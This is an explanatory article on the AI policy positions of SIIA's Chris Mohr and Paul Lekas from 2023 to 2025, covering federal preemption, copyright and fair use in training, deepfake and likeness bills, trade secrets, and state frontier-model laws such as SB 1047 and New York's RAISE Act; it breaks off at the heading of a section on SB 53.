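# Chris Mohr and Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association on AI policy

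## Whom Mohr and Lekas speak for, and the AI policy they set out in 2023

The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) is a Washington trade group that lobbies for companies that make software or sell information. Chris Mohr is its president, and Paul Lekas runs its public policy work. Since 2023 the two have argued, in testimony, letters and press statements, that the federal government should write the rules for artificial intelligence, that strict rules should apply only to risky uses, and that states should mostly refrain from regulating AI. They had set out most of these positions by the summer of 2023.

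SIIA has an unusual mix of members. In July 2023 SIIA (2023) told the White House that it had over 450 member companies, and attached a list of some that had built socially useful AI tools. The list included Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, as well as Pearson, which publishes educational material, RELX, which publishes scientific and legal information, Thomson Reuters, and Turnitin, whose software looks for plagiarism in student work. The reported count has since fallen, though the figures are approximate. Lekas (2025), in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, put it at nearly 400, and Mohr (2026), in *Written Testimony of Christopher A. Mohr*, at more than 350. SIIA's *2025 Policy Priorities* gives both "nearly 400" and "over 400".

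AI developers train their models on huge amounts of text and would like to use it freely, but publishers own much of the best text and want to be paid for it. SIIA's members include both, and Mohr told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that they would have to live under whatever Congress wrote "as claimants and as defendants." Some companies are on both sides, such as RELX, which sells databases and also builds AI products. SIIA can't easily ask Congress to settle the training question in favor of one side, because it would be lobbying against its own members. It can ask for things both sides want, such as uniform national rules, protection for trade secrets, and no change to existing copyright law. SIIA did not give this explanation for its program, but it fits the program well.

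Mohr is an intellectual property lawyer. According to Next TV's *SIIA Names Chris Mohr Interim President*, he joined SIIA in 2015 as general counsel and vice president for intellectual property, after 18 years in private practice. He became interim president in the summer of 2022, and SIIA (2023) announced on June 7 that the board had made the appointment permanent. The board's chair at the time came from RELX.

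Lekas has a background in government. IAPP's *Paul Lekas*, a speaker page from an association of privacy professionals, lists his work as deputy general counsel at the Defense Department, for the National Security Commission on AI, and on the Biden-Harris transition team. ASU+GSV Summit's *Paul Lekas*, from an education-technology conference, describes him as SIIA's subject matter expert on AI. SIIA's staff page, *Advancing the information industry*, gives Mohr's area as the "core issues impacting the information and content industries." In practice, Mohr has mostly worked on intellectual property and Lekas on AI regulation, with some overlap.

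Both men appear to still hold their posts in December 2026. Mohr testified as president and chief executive on June 30. The page on Lekas from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, gives his title as executive vice president and lists an event on August 26, 2026. No news of either man leaving has followed.

### Risk-based regulation and federal preemption

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for things that could do more harm. American law already treats medical devices this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires little of a company that makes tongue depressors and a great deal of one that makes pacemakers. Applied to AI, this approach spares harmless software from paperwork and lets officials concentrate on software that could hurt people. But someone has to rank the risks, usually in advance, and people can put an AI product to new uses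 more easily than a pacemaker. The main alternative is to regulate the most capable models themselves, regardless of how people later use them.

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Under the US Constitution, this happens when a state rule conflicts with a federal one. Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all, even where there is no conflict. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states add stricter rules, while a single national rulebook does not let them add any.

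Companies generally prefer a single federal rulebook because one product can then meet one set of requirements everywhere. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) described preemption as a well-established way to get "a single, predictable standard." The risk for everyone else is that Congress displaces state protections and puts little in their place. The choice was still open in late November 2026, when Congress was weighing a federal floor and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) covered another trade group's campaign for the single rulebook.

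### From the Senate hearing to the Blueprint

On May 16, 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new federal agency license the most capable AI models. In a statement on the hearing, Lekas said he was optimistic about AI but worried that "hype around generative AI will distract from critical issues that warrant government attention." He asked Congress to fund research, give agencies the resources to oversee high-risk systems, encourage technology that protects privacy and security, and deal with national security risks. He said any guardrails should take account of existing law and focus on the applications with the largest effects on rights, safety or security.

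The worry was reasonable, because software was already helping to decide who got a loan or a job interview, and most of it had nothing to do with chatbots. The argument was also convenient for SIIA. Several of its members built large models, and a Congress busy with hiring and lending software would be less likely to license those companies.

Lekas added detail to the program in July. On July 7 he sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a long submission for its planned national AI strategy. That month SIIA also published its *Blueprint for Government Oversight and Regulation of AI*, a short white paper that names him as the contact. The two texts share whole paragraphs, but each includes details the other lacks.

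SIIA wanted no new binding duties for most AI. It said developers of every system should follow good practice in testing and documentation, and it would otherwise rely on self-assessment and transparency. It suggested to the White House that a voluntary code of conduct could get companies to agree on a baseline. SIIA reasoned that vague or heavy rules would hold American firms back against foreign competitors and hurt small companies more than large ones.

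For high-risk systems, however, SIIA asked for a federal law that would define "high risk," name the agencies responsible, and give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a guiding role. NIST, a scientific agency with no regulatory powers, had published a voluntary guide that SIIA admired, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. SIIA's starting definition covered systems intended for applications that "pose a material risk of significantly harming people or property" or that endanger access to essential services. The Blueprint credits this wording to "an SIIA member," which SIIA identified in the submission as Google. Someone who read only the Blueprint would not learn that one of the largest AI developers had proposed the threshold for its own regulation, though a regulated company may well write a sensible definition.

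SIIA justified borrowing a definition partly by saying that the European Union's proposed AI Act had none. That is true only in the sense that the draft had no one-sentence definition. It did list high-risk uses, including screening job applicants.

Existing agencies would oversee AI in housing, health, utilities, employment, criminal justice, financial services and education, each deciding what counts as high-risk in its own field. SIIA argued that specialists can tell risky uses from trivial ones within the same sector, and that not every use of AI in a school is high-risk. Its best example was the FDA, which reviews AI-enabled medical devices and must authorize them before anyone can sell them. That model is demanding and close to licensing, and Lekas did not say whether other agencies should get the same power to keep a product off the market.

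SIIA firmly opposed a new digital regulator, which Altman had just proposed to the Senate. SIIA argued that it would take time and money and duplicate expertise that agencies already had. It wanted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, a small White House office, to coordinate the agencies instead, though it conceded that this office lacked the resources to do so. SIIA also wanted Congress to work on "oversight rather than enforcement," since laws against discrimination and unfair lending already apply whether a person or a program makes the decision.

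SIIA wrote that regulating general-purpose systems, which can write both essays and computer programs, at the development stage would be "a fool's errand," particularly once open-source versions had spread. It counted well over two dozen open-source language models already in circulation. It preferred restrictions on specific harmful uses that existing law did not cover, an approach it credited to IBM, which it noted was not a member.

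The Blueprint also asks Congress to fund AI expertise in the agencies, NIST's work, and the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers wider access to computing power and data. It asks Congress to leave intellectual property law unchanged. It says that training AI models on copyrighted works is in most cases fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and that the legal framework for licensed material "remains intact." This position could partly satisfy both developers and publishers, and it left their disagreement to the courts. Mohr discussed that disagreement with Congress in more detail. On patents, the Blueprint opposes letting an AI count as an inventor and letting people patent abstract ideas.

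### An illustration: three products under the Blueprint

SIIA did not publish worked cases, so the three products here are invented.

The worst likely outcome of using a spelling checker is an embarrassing email. Its maker would voluntarily test it, keep some documentation and tell customers roughly how it works, and no agency would need to look at it.

Employment is on SIIA's list of sensitive sectors, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, would decide whether tools that screen job applicants are high-risk. If so, it might require the maker to check whether the tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. The Civil Rights Act's ban on employment discrimination would apply either way. Google's definition does not clearly fit such a tool, because a lost job offer is not obviously a significant harm to a person, and a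 job is not an essential service. The EEOC would have to settle whether the definition fits before it did anything else.

Under SIIA's policy, the developer of a general-purpose model would have no binding obligations to the government on release, although SIIA encouraged developers to apply NIST's guide during design. If an employer then pasted in 500 résumés and asked the model for the best ten, that use would be high-risk, and the EEOC's rules would apply to it.

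The Blueprint has no rule for dividing these duties between the model's developer and the employer, or among three parties if a software company packaged the model as a hiring product. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never heard of this employer, and the employer knows the applicants but nothing about the training.

SIIA also did not decide who places a particular product in the high-risk class. Agencies would draw the boundaries, but companies that classified their own products would have a reason to call them low-risk, and agencies would need staff to do it that SIIA itself said they lacked. Enforcement is also weak, because a discrimination law lets officials act when a tool discriminates but does not clearly let them act against a vendor who skipped the required testing if the tool turned out not to discriminate.

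The larger gap is in the period before a general-purpose model has any known use. The Blueprint opens by recommending "tailored requirements" to reduce risk before deployment for systems that raise serious safety or rights concerns, yet a few pages later it dismisses regulating general-purpose systems during development. These positions are compatible if the early requirements apply only to products with a definite purpose, like the hiring tool. But then the requirements wouldn't cover a model that could help someone write malicious software until someone used it that way, and restricting use does little to stop a person who already intends to break the law.

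SIIA replied that capable models were already in circulation. That argument is strong for the models of 2023 but weaker for new and larger ones, which few companies could afford to train. A regulator could easily find those companies.

### Preemption before the state bills of 2024

Lekas did not mention state law in his statement on the Senate hearing. In his July 7 submission, he complained about a "patchwork" of state rules, but those rules were about consumer privacy. SIIA put the cost of duplicate compliance at $1 trillion over ten years. That figure was a projection of what such laws could cost, taken from a 2022 report titled *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*.

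The Blueprint applies this demand directly to AI: "Federal law must preempt state law on AI oversight." SIIA observed that states were already considering AI bills and predicted that these would repeat what had happened with privacy law, raising costs for companies and confusing consumers further. SIIA also wrote on its website that it was "crucial for federal law to take precedence over state law." SIIA called for preemption before the California and other state bills that Lekas fought from 2024 on, so its position can't have been only a reaction to the details of those bills. It reached that position by analogy with privacy law, when there were few state AI laws whose costs anyone could measure.

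In 2023 SIIA asked Congress for a single law that would preempt state oversight of AI and establish federal oversight of high-risk systems. Its *2025 Policy Priorities* still called for preemption and sector-based oversight, but now favored voluntary frameworks "over prescriptive regulatory approaches." The Blueprint did not specify whether states would lose their powers at once or only when federal rules were ready, or whether a state's ordinary consumer-protection law would still apply to products containing AI. SIIA answered the second question in a legislative roadmap of December 2025, which Mohr later told Congress would keep state laws that treat all technologies alike.

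## Mohr to Congress on copyright, likeness and trade secrets, 2023 to 2025

Copyright divides SIIA's members, and Mohr mostly advised Congress to wait. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI and copyright in July 2023, SIIA released a short statement in his name. He said that copyright law and fair use had worked for over two centuries, and that where AI raised hard questions, "the courts can successfully resolve them."

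A judge deciding whether copying without permission is fair use weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Purpose usually matters most, and it helps a defendant to show that the copying was "transformative," meaning roughly that it did something new with the work. AI developers argue that training meets this test because it uses a novel to teach a model how language works, rather than to entertain readers. Authors reply that developers copy whole books, for profit, to build products that can compete with those books. The statute has no formula for weighing the factors, so a lot depends on the facts of each case.

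In October 2023, Mohr signed *Artificial Intelligence & Copyright*, a fuller account that SIIA submitted as comments to the US Copyright Office. SIIA called legislation premature. It took no view on whether training infringes copyright and left that question to lawsuits already under way, although its July Blueprint had described training as fair use in most cases.

SIIA's comments supported each side on some points. In favor of publishers, it said that works keep their protection when they appear on the internet, and that developers should respect an owner's decision to restrict or license them. It opposed a broad exemption for data mining like Singapore's. It also said that companies selling copies of other people's works as training data face a different legal risk from the developers who train on them. Similarly, a copy shop can't make a business of supplying copies of an article that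 a student may copy for private study.

SIIA opposed any special duty under copyright law for developers to disclose training data. It also wanted the technical standards that let owners control the use of their work online to be voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is stricter and requires developers to identify and honor owners' opt-outs. American publishers also wanted more than SIIA was offering. The Association of American Publishers (AAP, 2023) told the Copyright Office that owners "vigorously contest" the idea that they should stop objecting because developers had already invested on the assumption of fair use.

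### How courts have ruled on training

Courts have since begun the sorting that Mohr expected. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research tool on the editorial summaries of its competitor Thomson Reuters. In June Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the Claude models on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. In December *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a staff paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee, reported over 50 lawsuits on AI training, and the *New York Times* case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending.

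Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case two days after Alsup's decision, but his reasoning was much less friendly to developers. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it did not reproduce their words. Mass Law Blog called this a new theory that could do significant damage to generative AI if other courts adopted it.

The rulings fit Mohr's view that the answer depends on the facts. Thomson Reuters and Meta were both on SIIA's 2023 list of members, and each won its case. But trial court decisions do not bind other judges. Lee (2025), a law professor who reviewed the Anthropic and Meta rulings for a Senate subcommittee, still called the issue a "novel question of law." Meanwhile, the administration has linked access to copyrighted training material with military strength and competition with China, according to Shimel (2026)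 in *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*

### The 2024 testimony on likeness

Copyright protects works such as songs and photographs, but it does not protect a person's voice or face. Digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a real person, therefore raise a separate problem. Mohr (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property, Part II*, his testimony of February 2 to a House Judiciary subcommittee, proposed three questions for Congress to ask before it legislated:

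- Does existing law already address the injury, and do older technologies cause it too?
- Does generative AI create any specific risks of its own?
- What limits should a new law have, including those of the First Amendment?

The questions put the burden of proof on whoever wants a new law.

Mohr then turned to section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state laws that give people rights equivalent to copyright. Courts let a state claim proceed only if it has an "extra element" that makes it qualitatively different from a claim of wrongful copying. If one company copies another's work and sells it, for example, courts routinely throw out a state claim that the seller was "unjustly enriched," because the complaint is really about copying. Mohr concluded that a likeness law should begin by naming a harm other than copying, because otherwise it could become a second copyright law without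 copyright's limits.

This is a reasonable rule for drafting, but it doesn't legally prevent a federal law. Section 301 restricts the states, and Congress can still create a new federal right.

Mohr next argued that the law already covered much of the harm. The federal Lanham Act lets celebrities sue over false endorsements, such as T-shirts that suggest a star approved them. State "rights of publicity" also protect a person's identity from commercial use even when nobody is confused. Johnny Carson used one to stop a company from selling "Here's Johnny" portable toilets. People can also sue for defamation, for publicity that puts them in a false light, or for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Since 2022, a federal law has let people sue when someone shares their intimate images without consent.

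The list is accurate, but it's more useful to Carson than to most people. Endorsement and publicity claims mainly protect identities with commercial value, and the other state claims vary from place to place. A teenager whose classmates circulate a fake nude might have a claim for emotional distress, but her family would have to find a lawyer and identify whoever made the picture.

Mohr also warned that a law requiring consent for every digital replica would raise First Amendment problems. Filmmakers portray real people, satirists imitate politicians, and news programs show fakes to report on them. Mohr expected courts to apply strict scrutiny to a law without exceptions for such uses. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that a restriction on speech is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

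He did find one gap worth filling. The 2022 law on intimate images relied on a definition written for actual sexual conduct, so it was unclear whether it covered fakes. He proposed a narrow federal law on sexual deepfakes with three elements:

- The victim is identifiable and did not consent.
- The maker knew there was no consent, or recklessly disregarded the question.
- The law has suitable exceptions for expressive works and other privileged uses.

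In June SIIA and two other technology groups asked Congress to act on intimate image deepfakes. SIIA's *Federal Legislation on Intimate Image Deepfakes* (2024) backed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images. The groups liked that the bill targeted individuals and preserved Section 230, which shields online platforms from most liability for what users post.

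Congress instead passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made forgeries, with exceptions for matters of public concern. This is close to what Mohr had proposed. The Act is narrower than his proposal because it punishes people who publish or threaten to publish a fake but not someone who makes one and keeps it. It also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Mohr had not asked for any duty on platforms, but he later said that SIIA had championed the Act.

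### From opposing NO FAKES to asking for amendments

The much broader NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and likeness, whether or not the replica is sexual. In a 2024 statement for SIIA, Lekas called the bill "too broad" and said it was "not the answer" in its current form. In January 2025 SIIA joined a coalition against a similar bill in Virginia, arguing among other things that the state already had protections.

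By June 2026 SIIA supported a federal right in principle. On June 16, SIIA and three other trade groups sent Congress a letter about the problems they saw in the current bill. Two weeks later, in *Digital Replicas & Judicial Site Blocking*, Mohr (2026) told a House subcommittee what SIIA's objections were. He said Congress should now discuss how to draft the right rather than whether to create it.

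Mohr presented this as an application of his 2024 questions. The questions were nearly the same, but his answer to the first had changed. In 2024 he had cited state publicity and privacy laws as a reason for Congress to hold back, and in 2026 he cited the differences among those laws as a reason for it to act. One change in between was Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, which made some distributors of voice-cloning software liable. A federal law that replaced such state laws would be worth more to SIIA's members than one that added to them.

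Preemption was the first of his four objections. The bill would override state law only for replicas "in an expressive work," and it would leave in place any state law that existed on January 2, 2025, including Tennessee's. The sponsors don't dispute this reading, and the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* lists "preempting future state laws" among the bill's features.

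His second objection was that the bill makes it easier to take material down than to put it back. A person who wanted a video removed could sign the request electronically, while a user who wanted it restored would have to sign on paper in front of a notary. Many services, including app stores and most video-streaming companies, would have no procedure for restoring material. Because damages could reach $750,000 per work, Mohr expected companies to remove material before checking whether the request was valid. NetChoice, which signed the letter, made the same complaint, as did Trendacosta (2026) in *Tell Congress* for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that wants Congress to target the privacy harms directly.

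The notary rule is hard to defend. But Mohr also called the TAKE IT DOWN Act "the model worth emulating," and that law has no procedure for users to contest a removal. The omission does less damage there because intimate images published without consent are seldom political satire, but the Act is still an odd model for someone worried about wrongful takedowns.

Third, Mohr wanted clearer protection for general-purpose AI tools and a requirement that the person who made a replica intended to make one. He feared that someone could be liable for an accidental lookalike under the current text. He acknowledged in a footnote that the Senate committee had already added an amendment on coincidental resemblance. That amendment may already address part of his concern.

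Mohr's last objection was that the bill is vague about services outside its main takedown system. They would be liable only if they knew about an unauthorized replica or deliberately avoided knowing. That gives them real protection, but Mohr argued that a service with no clear procedure would still remove anything somebody complained about.

Supporters could say that the bill already addresses much of his 2024 warning. It excludes news, commentary, satire and parody, and exempts libraries and schools. Its endorsers include the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and YouTube, whose parent company also owns Google, an SIIA member. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced it unanimously on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow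 Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

### Trade secrets and DeepSeek

Mohr's testimony of May 7, 2025 dealt with trade secrets, on which his members agree more easily. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. In *Protecting Our Edge*, Mohr (2025) listed the parts of an AI system that can qualify, including the algorithms, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), the training data and the training methods. Even a record of failed experiments can be a trade secret, since a rival could use it to avoid repeating them.

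A developer's way of selecting, cleaning and labeling raw text from the internet may be secret, even though the text itself is not. Mohr explained that developers often prefer secrecy to patents because a patent requires them to publish the invention. But the law protects a trade secret only against "improper means" such as theft, bribery or spying, so anyone who works it out from lawfully acquired information may use it.

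Mohr accused China of a coordinated campaign to take American technology. He said it required foreign companies to form joint ventures with Chinese partners, bought firms for their technology, and used regulation to push companies into sharing what they knew. He added that hackers had also taken technology. He thought American law was adequate but hard to enforce in China, where a company suing over stolen secrets has no right to demand the other side's documents before trial.

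Some of Mohr's evidence was good. Prosecutors had charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Google had also reported that more than 20 Chinese-backed groups had tried to misuse its Gemini model, and that one had asked Gemini about its own architecture. Mohr's figure for the total cost of Chinese theft, $225 billion to $600 billion a year, is much weaker because it dates from 2017, before modern language models, and he himself called it out of date.

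Mohr made his boldest claim about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that had nearly matched leading American ones with less computing power. He said it "was almost certainly built by stealing and distilling" American products. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers, which can cost much less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

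Mohr cited two sources for this. One was a *New York Times* article reporting OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek "may have" improperly harvested its data. The other was a thread on OpenAI's user forum, where people had noticed that R1's answers resembled GPT-4's and that R1 sometimes called itself a version of ChatGPT. But the web contains a lot of ChatGPT's writing, and a model trained on enough of it can learn to use that name without any deliberate distillation. Mohr also wrote that it was "unclear what data they used and how," which is difficult to reconcile with "almost certainly."

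DeepSeek denied deliberately distilling other models when it published its research on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025, but acknowledged that its web data included text generated by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The accusation makes Mohr's general worry more credible, but it concerns a different American model and doesn't establish how DeepSeek built R1.

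Even if DeepSeek distilled GPT-4, it may not have stolen a trade secret. OpenAI sells access to its models' answers, so the answers are not secret, and studying a product to learn how it works is generally lawful. OpenAI's terms of use forbid using the answers to build a competing model, so the company might have a good claim for breach of contract. Mohr did not address the harder question of whether breaking those terms also counts as "improper means."

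He asked Congress for four things:

- more help with cybersecurity for small companies
- continued attention to trade secrets when the government reviews foreign investments
- work with allies to build AI infrastructure without Huawei and other Chinese suppliers
- disclosure of who pays for patent lawsuits, especially when the money is foreign

Mohr made the last request because he worried that a foreign government could fund an American lawsuit to get hold of trade secrets. Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents from the other, and in a patent case these may include trade secrets. He cited a congressional watchdog's report, which had found people who knew of Chinese involvement in funding patent cases but did not know how common it was. A judge who knew about the funding could restrict who saw the documents, so the request seems sensible even if the problem is rare.

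None of the four would do much about distillation. A company can distill a model by paying for an account and asking the model questions, without hacking anyone, buying a firm or filing a lawsuit.

### Disclosure of training data

Mohr ended the 2025 testimony by warning Congress against "mandating detailed disclosure of AI training data sets." A detailed list could show competitors how a developer chose its data. He thought courts could decide what to reveal in each case and protect the rest, so no new rules were necessary. SIIA had similarly told the Copyright Office in 2023 that there was no evidence that the existing rules for obtaining documents in lawsuits were inadequate.

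But those rules help only people who have already sued. A copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied the work, and needs some reason to believe this before filing. (SIIA's comments put this burden on the defendant, which must be a slip.) The California committees' staff reported that many creators do not know whether developers used their works. Their paper described search tools that let authors and artists check some well-known datasets, but these tools can't search datasets that developers keep private.

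Rights holders see this as part of a wider loss of control. Authors Guild (2025) told the White House that writers cannot stop AI companies from using their work and must also compete with what the models produce. It wants developers to license the works they train on. An author can hardly negotiate a license, or sue a developer for not having one, without knowing that the developer has used the book.

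*Bartz* offers some support to both sides. The court's ruling described how Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, which shows that a lawsuit can make such facts public, as Mohr expected. But the case could be brought only because some authors already had enough information to sue.

A narrower rule might meet much of the need. For example, a developer could let copyright owners search for their own works without publishing how it filtered, weighted or labeled the data. A determined competitor could still learn something from this, but far less than from a full list. Mohr's trade secret argument is strongest against detailed public disclosure, and he did not explain why it would also rule out a search tool.

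## Lekas's case against state AI laws, 2024 to October 2025

In 2024 and 2025 Lekas opposed state bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. At first he mostly argued that particular bills set requirements that could not be met. By October 2025, after California had passed a much milder law, he was arguing that states should not regulate frontier models even with better-drafted bills.

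### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took about 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of Wiener's next bill. Developers would have had to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Penalties for causing harm could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

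On August 8, 2024, the *Los Angeles Times* published opposing pieces by Last and Lekas (2024). Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, supported the bill. Lekas argued that it would force developers to "anticipate and mitigate every possible way that their models might be misused." Nobody could do that, he wrote, especially without accepted technical standards for measuring the risk. He compared the bill to halting production of a medicine because somebody had overdosed on it.

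The medicine is a poor example for his side because drug companies have to test their products before they sell them. Last cited prescription drugs for that reason, and SIIA itself had held up the FDA as a model in 2023.

Lekas also overstated the bill's demands. It covered critical harms rather than every misuse, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* points out that it required reasonable care and let developers design the details of their own safety plans. Legislators had softened the text in mid-August, replacing an earlier duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety. In a statement on SIIA's website later that month, Lekas acknowledged "positive changes" but still asked lawmakers to pause. The industry's main argument stayed the same after the amendments. On August 30, SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association told Governor Gavin Newsom in their *Request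 for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that developers would have to "attempt the impossible."

His point about standards was better. When members of Congress made a similar complaint, The Nation (2024) replied that developers only had to "consider" industry practice and guidance from bodies like NIST, which had begun to provide it. But a developer would still have had to guess what a court would call reasonable care in a field with little settled practice.

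Lekas wanted the federal government to coordinate oversight through NIST's AI Safety Institute. The institute worked with developers by voluntary agreement, so for the time being his proposal meant advice and testing instead of enforceable duties.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September, accepting much of SIIA's argument for regulating uses of AI. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they performed basic functions, and ignored whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings. He also warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security," since smaller models might be just as dangerous. But he accepted very little of SIIA's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. He rejected the view that California had no role in national security, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

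### Colorado's law on high-risk uses

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, regulates uses of AI. SIIA's response to it therefore helps show whether the group objected to the kind of rule or to a state making it.

The Act covers systems that help make important decisions about people in areas such as housing, jobs and health care. Developers and the businesses that deploy their systems must take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers must document risks and summarize their training data. Deployers must assess each system every year, explain adverse decisions and let people appeal. A company that finds and fixes a violation has a defense if it also follows NIST's risk framework, which SIIA had praised in 2023.

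SIIA's unsigned article *Colorado Enacts Expansive AI Consumer Protection Bill, But More Work Is Needed* listed concerns about small businesses, hasty drafting, workability and the state's capacity to oversee the law. SIIA did not call for repeal and planned to work with Colorado on improvements. It responded much more mildly to this law than to SB 1047. SIIA seems to have cared about both questions, but it fought hardest when a state regulated the models themselves.

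Bethany Abbate made SIIA's detailed requests to a working group of state AI policymakers. According to SIIA's *Striking the Balance*, she asked states to follow NIST's framework, protect trade secrets, and place responsibility mainly on deployers, the businesses that use a model. SIIA's 2023 Blueprint had left open how to divide duties between developers and deployers, and the last request partly settles that question in developers' favor.

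Colorado officials came to share some of the concerns. Attorney General Phil Weiser supported revising the law. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he told legislators that the law had moved quickly and "would have benefited from a more fulsome process." Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) reported that lawmakers failed to agree on amendments in August 2025 and postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026. Tech Policy Press' *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power in State* blamed industry groups for the delay and accused them of trying to weaken consumer protections. The law could have had both real drafting problems and opponents who did not want them fixed.

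### The RAISE Act as New York passed it

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from deploying models in New York that posed an unreasonable risk of death or injury.

SIIA and seven other groups had written to legislative leaders in May. Their letter, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, opposed annual independent audits and other checks before release, which they said would slow development and burden startups. They also objected to making developers liable when other people misused their models, which they compared to holding a carmaker responsible for every accident on the road.

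The startup argument was weak. Encode, an advocacy group that backed the bill, replied that it applied only to developers spending at least $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Few of the 2,000 New York AI startups that the coalition mentioned could have spent close to that much. Encode also denied that developers had to foresee every misuse, since the bill dealt with incidents that could cause more than 100 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

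But Encode understated the bill's requirements when it wrote that RAISE "only requires developers to report" on their testing for these risks. The bill also banned unreasonably risky models, and a developer could break that rule even after filing every report. The coalition also noticed that the bill exempted Empire AI, a state-backed university computing project. If a model's capabilities make it dangerous, it is hard to see why a university's model should be exempt.

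Assemblymember Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a company which takes safety seriously can lose to a competitor that skips steps, so a legal minimum protects the careful company as well as the public. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, Bores and his fellow sponsor Gounardes (2025) wrote that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. The industry cannot easily call safety planning unworkable in New York after volunteering for it in Europe, although the European code did not settle whether New York's ban on risky releases was workable.

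In July, SIIA asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill. She signed it in December, but only after reaching a deal with legislators to rewrite it.

### The moratorium of 2025

Congress was meanwhile considering a provision in the House budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions. In his June statement on the moratorium, Lekas pointed to nearly 1,000 state AI bills. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

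The count is a poor measure of the burden on companies, because most bills never become law and many that do have nothing to do with building AI. Fu and Phillips-Robins reported in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law* (2025) that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-made sexual images of children or of people who had not consented, and seventeen dealt with AI in political advertising. Others set up study groups or funded research. Only Colorado's law put broad duties on developers.

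Lekas had praised some of these laws in his *Los Angeles Times* article, writing that states had "led the way" and naming five with laws on intimate deepfakes or AI in election advertising. State legislators warned that the moratorium would block many such rules. The House exempted laws with criminal penalties, which would have kept some of these laws in force.

Gonzalez, Hester and colleagues (2025) made the best reply to the patchwork argument in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off at the Knees*. These state legislators, writing with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that Congress had no federal law to offer, so the practical choice was between state laws and almost nothing, rather than between fifty state laws and one good federal law. Forty state attorneys general from both parties made the same objection in a letter to Congress that May.

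The legislators were less convincing on cost and on the Constitution. They called the costs of regulation modest and criticized their opponents for not estimating them, but gave no estimate of their own. They also said the moratorium probably violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states any powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. But Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and often overrides state law. Fu and Phillips-Robins identified a narrower problem. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can't simply forbid states to legislate in a field but has to create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct, and a bare moratorium might not meet that requirement.

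### The October 2025 article on SB 53

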